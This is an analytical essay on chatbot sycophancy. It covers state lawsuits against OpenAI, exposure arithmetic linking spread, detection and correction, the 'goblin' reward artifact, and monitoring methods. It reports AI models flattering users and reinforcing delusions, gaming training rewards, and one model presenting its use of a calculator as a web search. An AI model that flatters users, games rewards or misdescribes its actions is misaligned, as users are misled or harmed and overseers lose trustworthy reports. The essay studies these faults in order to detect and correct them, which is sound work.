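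Some users who want less flattery may not be able to get it. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports another plaintiff's claim that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its answers with questions and suggestions, but it kept doing so. If her claim is true, a test that measured return visits would have counted her continued use as approval.

Individual stories like these don't show how many users prefer candor. A months-long A/B test of two equally warm models, only one of them sycophantic, would be much better evidence, but no company seems to have published one.

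### The legal cost

Sycophancy has also become a legal risk. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, citing at least six deaths. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation. Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the investigation covers sycophantic behavior and how the company keeps users engaged.

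On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Arizona calls ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic" in its complaint (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). The states treat some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

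The states have not yet proved their case. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson answered the October suits by pointing to protections such as parental controls and break reminders, and said that no system is perfect.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Losing those profits would directly weaken the incentive to keep a sycophantic model. But legal costs come late, since the states sued almost 18 months after the April 2025 update, whereas a company can measure return visits within a week.

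The lawsuits also concentrate on extreme harms, such as suicide, violence and delusions. Someone who never apologizes to a friend because a chatbot took their side is unlikely to sue. Legal pressure may therefore lead companies to protect users in crisis without reducing everyday flattery.

However, lawsuits can reveal harms that user ratings cannot. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a case in which a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She was not the user, so she could not rate the responses.

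Both pressures are growing for OpenAI. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the company has filed confidentially to go public at a possible valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Investors will want ChatGPT to keep its users, but will also want to know how much the lawsuits might cost.

### Patients who already have the prescription

Doctors face a similar problem when they try to withdraw a drug. Opioid prescribing fell much less among pain specialists than among emergency physicians, probably because it is easier not to start a patient on a drug than to stop one the patient already takes. OpenAI likewise met little resistance when it stopped making new versions of GPT-4o, but a great deal when it removed the version people were using.

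The comparison has limits. Opioids cause physical dependence, so a patient who objects to stopping suddenly may have a sound medical reason. Patients also mostly argue with their own doctors, while GPT-4o's users could all put pressure on one company, which could restore the model for every subscriber with a single decision.

Resistance may also fade after the change. In the Kaiser Permanente study described earlier, patients whose doctors reduced their opioid doses were no less satisfied with their care. Nobody seems to have tracked whether GPT-4o's users became equally satisfied with its successors.

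### How soon a habit gains defenders

When a habit reaches millions of people in days, some can come to defend it before anyone has measured its harms. Cheng and colleagues included GPT-4o among the 11 models they tested, but their study appeared in *Science* on March 26, 2026, nearly two years after the model's launch and six weeks after its retirement from ChatGPT. By then, users who wanted to keep the model had organized, gotten it restored, and lost access to it again.

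A model can reach people quickly, but they take longer to become attached to it. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, and apparently nobody campaigned to bring it back. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been the default for well over a year before OpenAI first removed it. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, which found that relationships with the companion chatbot generally formed gradually.

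Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in a thousand becomes attached enough to the habit to protest its removal, but only after three months of use. A model that reaches 100 million people on its first day would have no defenders of the habit after a week and 100,000 after six months. If it gained the same 100 million users steadily over ten years, it would have only 2,500 defenders after six months, because 2.5 million people would have used it for at least three months. Fast spread therefore makes slow detection a bigger problem, since so many users become attached at the same time. The speed of spread matters much less if the company recognizes the fault within days.

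## Whether faster spread allows faster correction

Releasing a model to everyone and rolling it back can each take about a day, but a subtle habit may go unrecognized for much longer. A simple formula shows how much each period adds to people's total exposure to the habit.

### Adding up the exposure

Suppose that a habit eventually reaches N people. The number rises steadily from zero to N over the spread time S, stays at N for the detection lag D, and falls steadily back to zero over the correction time C. During the rise, the habit reaches N/2 people on average, which adds up to N × S/2 person-days. The plateau adds N × D, and the fall adds N × C/2. The total is

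exposure = N × (S/2 + D + C/2)

Here D starts when the habit has finished spreading, whereas in the earlier timelines it started when the habit first appeared. The total is the same whether the rise and fall are straight lines or symmetrical S-shaped curves.

The table applies the formula to three examples with invented numbers. The first resembles the April 2025 ChatGPT update, counting only the day the rollback itself took. The third is loosely based on opioid prescribing.

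| Illustration | S | D | C | Exposure | Share due to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous fault in a chatbot | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day | 3N person-days | 67% |
| Subtle fault in the same chatbot | 1 day | 300 days | 1 day | 301N person-days | 99.7% |
| Habit in a profession | 15 years | 5 years | 15 years | 20N person-years | 25% |

With the subtle fault, releasing the model in an hour instead of a day would reduce each person's exposure by about half a day, while recognizing the fault in half the time would reduce it by 150 days. In the profession, three-quarters of the exposure comes from slow spread and slow correction. The profession also has by far the most exposure per person, so the chatbot with the subtle fault would have to reach about 24 times as many people to match the profession's total.

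Engineers who run large online services use a similar calculation. *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a Google Cloud guide (Sachto, 2022), adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, and accounts for how many users the failure affects and how often it happens. Detection can be so quick in this field that the guide counts even a five-minute delay in processing logs. Flattering answers are harder to detect because they don't produce errors that a computer can count, as failed requests do.

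### Updates made before a harm is visible

A model may change many times before a slow harm becomes visible. For example, a company that updates its model every five hours will make 144 updates in the 30 days a harm might take to appear.

| Time between updates | Updates in 30 days | Updates in 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (Cursor's Composer at its fastest) | 144 | 1,440 |
| 1 day (Taobao's search suggestions) | 30 | 300 |
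| 27 days (average for Meta's characters) | 1 | 11 |
| 10 weeks (roughly the longest gap for ChatGPT in 2026) | 0 | 4 |

Later updates may build on the habit, because a company that continues training from its current weights starts each update with the habit already in place. Starting again from older weights helps only partly, because the habit can return through the data. Meta's training process for its characters begins with a standard Llama 3.1 model, but Nie and colleagues explain that for each update the team rebuilt part of the training data from recent conversations, which contain the previous model's replies.

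OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless habit that persisted in this way. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed, but the amount didn't seem alarming. The company found the cause only after the word became more common still with GPT-5.4. A reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Training had also spread the habit to answers for people who hadn't chosen that personality.

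OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them. The company had taken about four months to explain the habit, even though anyone could measure it by searching for a word.

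The concentration of goblin mentions in one personality helped OpenAI find their source. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest. OpenAI would not have had this clue if everyone had used the same personality.

Saved checkpoints also help when a single update introduced the fault. A developer with 144 checkpoints can test the middle one, see which half contains the change, and repeat, finding the update in about eight tests. This doesn't work if the habit grew gradually. Suppose flattery rose from 5% to 50% of answers over 144 updates, each raising the log-odds by the same amount. No update would have added more than about half a percentage point, so none would stand out.

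### The case for faster correction

One company can correct a model everywhere it runs the service, while medicine has many separate authorities. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that 179 of these drugs were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. Some of the 179 may never have been sold elsewhere, but in many cases patients in other countries probably kept taking a drug that one country had judged too dangerous.

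A company can also experiment much faster than a profession can. To test whether a reward causes a habit, it can train two models that differ only in that reward and compare them within days, as Meta did with hearts. If the newer version is worse, the company can restore a saved checkpoint.

Frequent updates may even prevent some faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that a five-hour cycle lets Composer learn almost entirely from reactions to its current version, and that training on reactions to older versions would make it more likely to push a behavior past the point where it still helps. They also describe each attempt to game the reward as a "bug report" that developers can use to improve training. Cursor's repairs to Composer and Meta's recovery after version 12 support the idea that developers who monitor a training loop can fix it as they go.

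Releasing a model can be a way to find its faults. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone. If so, frequent releases will also let a company learn about such problems more often.

These are strong arguments for a short correction time, and the April 2025 rollback supports them. They give less reason to expect a short detection lag. Composer made fewer edits and version 12 reduced use, so in both cases a metric the company already tracked got worse. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no such metric revealed the milder flattery in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

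### The case against

The ratings that spread an approval-seeking habit also make it look like an improvement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a three-week randomized study of 1,364 Americans. One group discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, a second with one that stayed neutral, and a third with one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

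People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people who talked to the neutral one. They also felt more understood, increasingly so over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that looked only at ratings or users' choice of model would have released the model that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

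The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But the study gives some reason for optimism, because it needed only three weeks and far fewer people than an ordinary A/B test, and the company would mainly have to ask a different question.

Some effects take longer to appear. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a chatbot trained to seek a relationship with users improved their mood at first, but the improvement shrank from session to session. The chatbot had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health. Participants who had emotional conversations ended the month with worse emotional health than the others. A single conversation had no such effect, so a one-session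 test would have missed it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being. This is weaker evidence of cause because the study was not randomized and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. But the study shows how long such effects can take to measure. A company that updated its model as often as Meta did would release about 13 versions between the two surveys.

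Slow change also helps by leaving differences between people that researchers can compare. In a study of American emergency departments, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared heavier and lighter prescribers of opioids within the same hospital. The heavier prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of patients, and the lighter prescribers to 7.3%. The patients were similar, but those who saw a heavier prescriber had 1.30 times the odds of long-term opioid use over the next year. If every doctor had adopted the same prescribing rate at once, researchers could not have made this comparison.

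Slow spread also limits how many people a habit has reached by the time someone recognizes it. The exposure formula leaves out this advantage because D starts when the spread ends. Suppose instead that researchers need 300 days from the first appearance to recognize a harm. By then, a model that everyone received on the first day would have reached all N people, while a habit that spread steadily over ten years would have reached about 8% of them.

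But slow change only gives people the opportunity to compare and object. Doctors have had decades to notice unneeded antibiotic prescribing and still have not fully corrected it. Barnett and colleagues analyzed visits from 2008 to 2011 and published in 2017, so the evidence existed for years before anyone reported the result. Doctors dropped hormone therapy quickly because a large trial had produced clear evidence of harm, not because the habit had spread slowly.

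The history of withdrawn drugs also suggests that detection is slow in medicine. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of eight years between a drug's launch and the first published report of the harm that led to its withdrawal, and another six years until the first country withdrew it. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four and three years. These figures leave out harmful drugs that are still on sale, so they may be too low.

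Drugs whose harms became known soon after launch tended to stay on the market just as long after the first report as other drugs. Doctors and regulators may need time to judge whether a report is right, however early it comes. Recognizing a habit in a chatbot can involve the same delay. OpenAI took four months after its first count of goblins to discover the cause.

### When correction is fast

Faster spread allows faster correction under three conditions. The fault must soon affect something that the company measures and would not mistake for success. The company must have an earlier version without the fault or know how to train the fault away. The people in charge must also be willing to accept lower ratings, preferably before many users become attached to the habit.

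The April 2025 update nearly met these conditions, although the March version that replaced it was still somewhat sycophantic. GPT-4o's milder everyday sycophancy did not meet them, because there was no obviously better version to restore and many users later fought to keep the model.

A correction can also fail in the next model. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced the goblins in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had more of them even though it never had that personality. For the correction to last, the company has to remove the cause from its rewards and data before it trains the next model on them.

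### Measures that don't depend on approval

The most direct way to shorten the detection lag is to measure the habit itself. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta did something like this for style, tracking features such as emojis and stock phrases in the training data and in the model's answers after each stage of training. If a feature was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, the team had an early sign that training might exaggerate it. A company could track unearned praise in the same way, but it would need a language model to judge each case, and the model would make mistakes.

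A company can also look for a habit before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of bad behavior, then checked the predictions after release. Across several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of roughly ten. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction might be 15 or about 7.

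The method would have caught a fault in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. If the company added a good test for flattery, it might detect a large increase before any user received the model. Professions have no equivalent, because past appointments can't be replayed with a different doctor. However, OpenAI simulates only one reply per conversation, so the method may miss a model that gives in after repeated pressure. It also can't show what happens to the person afterward.

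Automated monitoring can continue the search once a model is in use. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes scanning a chatbot's replies for risk factors for psychological harm, which outsiders could do without access to the weights. According to the paper, these risk factors describe the chatbot's behavior, not harm to users, and researchers still have to find out which ones predict harm. One of the detectors may also misclassify fictional narration as the model's own behavior.

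Social media companies have more experience with such measures. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), specialists from industry and universities distinguish engagement, such as clicks and likes, from quality scores that don't depend on the viewer. Many platforms use both, and the specialists generally believe that quality scores help keep users in the long run. Platforms also survey random samples of users, so they don't rely on the few who press buttons. But a survey about a flattering answer still measures approval. Questions about well-being are more independent of approval, although changes to a feed seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

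### Keeping some users on the old version

Companies can also keep a small group of users, called a long-term holdout, on the old version for months or years. Facebook did this in reverse by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than others after one month, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but less active after two years.

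YouTube saw a similar reversal when it began showing fewer "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. According to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, worse search results make people search more at first, because they have to try again, but later drive them away. In each case, a short test would have favored the worse product.

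Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the experts thought reversals were more likely for some changes, including those to content quality. Flattery probably belongs in this group, since it can please people immediately but serve them worse later. Companies also choose which experiments to continue, so the published results may not be representative.

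Even without a reversal, a short test can greatly underestimate an effect. The experts said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, it reaches only about 15% of it after a week, compared with nearly 88% after three months.

Holdouts take up user traffic and can delay new versions, according to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. *SQR* (2018), a paper on running online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts end without anyone having learned anything, and recommends starting one only with a clear question. For an approval-seeking habit, that question has to cover more than whether people come back. Facebook's users eventually became less active, but someone who trusts a flattering chatbot may never do so.

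Frequent updates make the results harder to interpret. If the main model changes every few weeks, the difference between the holdout group and everyone else reflects the combined effect of all those changes. Sigerson and colleagues list separating these effects as an unsolved problem. A company could still use the comparison to detect that something had gone wrong, and could then start looking for the cause in saved checkpoints.

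### Releasing to fewer people, and less often

Sachto recommends releasing changes gradually, over hours, days or weeks, so that engineers can find a fault before it affects everyone. Suppose a fault takes 30 days to recognize. If the company gives the model to only 1% of its N users during that time, the exposure is 0.3N person-days, compared with about 30N if everyone gets it at once. One percent of ChatGPT's users would still be millions of people, enough to detect fairly small effects.

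However, a gradual release doesn't make anyone recognize the fault sooner. If recognition takes 300 days, a 30-day trial will end before anyone notices the fault, and will only spare most users the first month of exposure. The trial can even do harm if the company measures the wrong thing, as happened with OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update.

A company can also wait longer between updates. Amazon Web Services' *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* advises against releasing changes in quick succession without "bake time", a waiting period that lets problems appear. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, waiting 30 days between updates would reduce the number of updates released in that time from 144 to one, which would make the cause much easier to find.

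Limiting updates also delays useful changes and makes the training data less current. A company could reduce these drawbacks by limiting only the updates that train on users' approval, while still releasing security fixes and rollbacks immediately. It could also keep examples from a suspect model out of the next model's training data until it has explained the fault. In the goblin case, this might have meant setting some data aside for four months. That would be excessive for a verbal quirk but could be worthwhile for a habit that changes the advice people receive.
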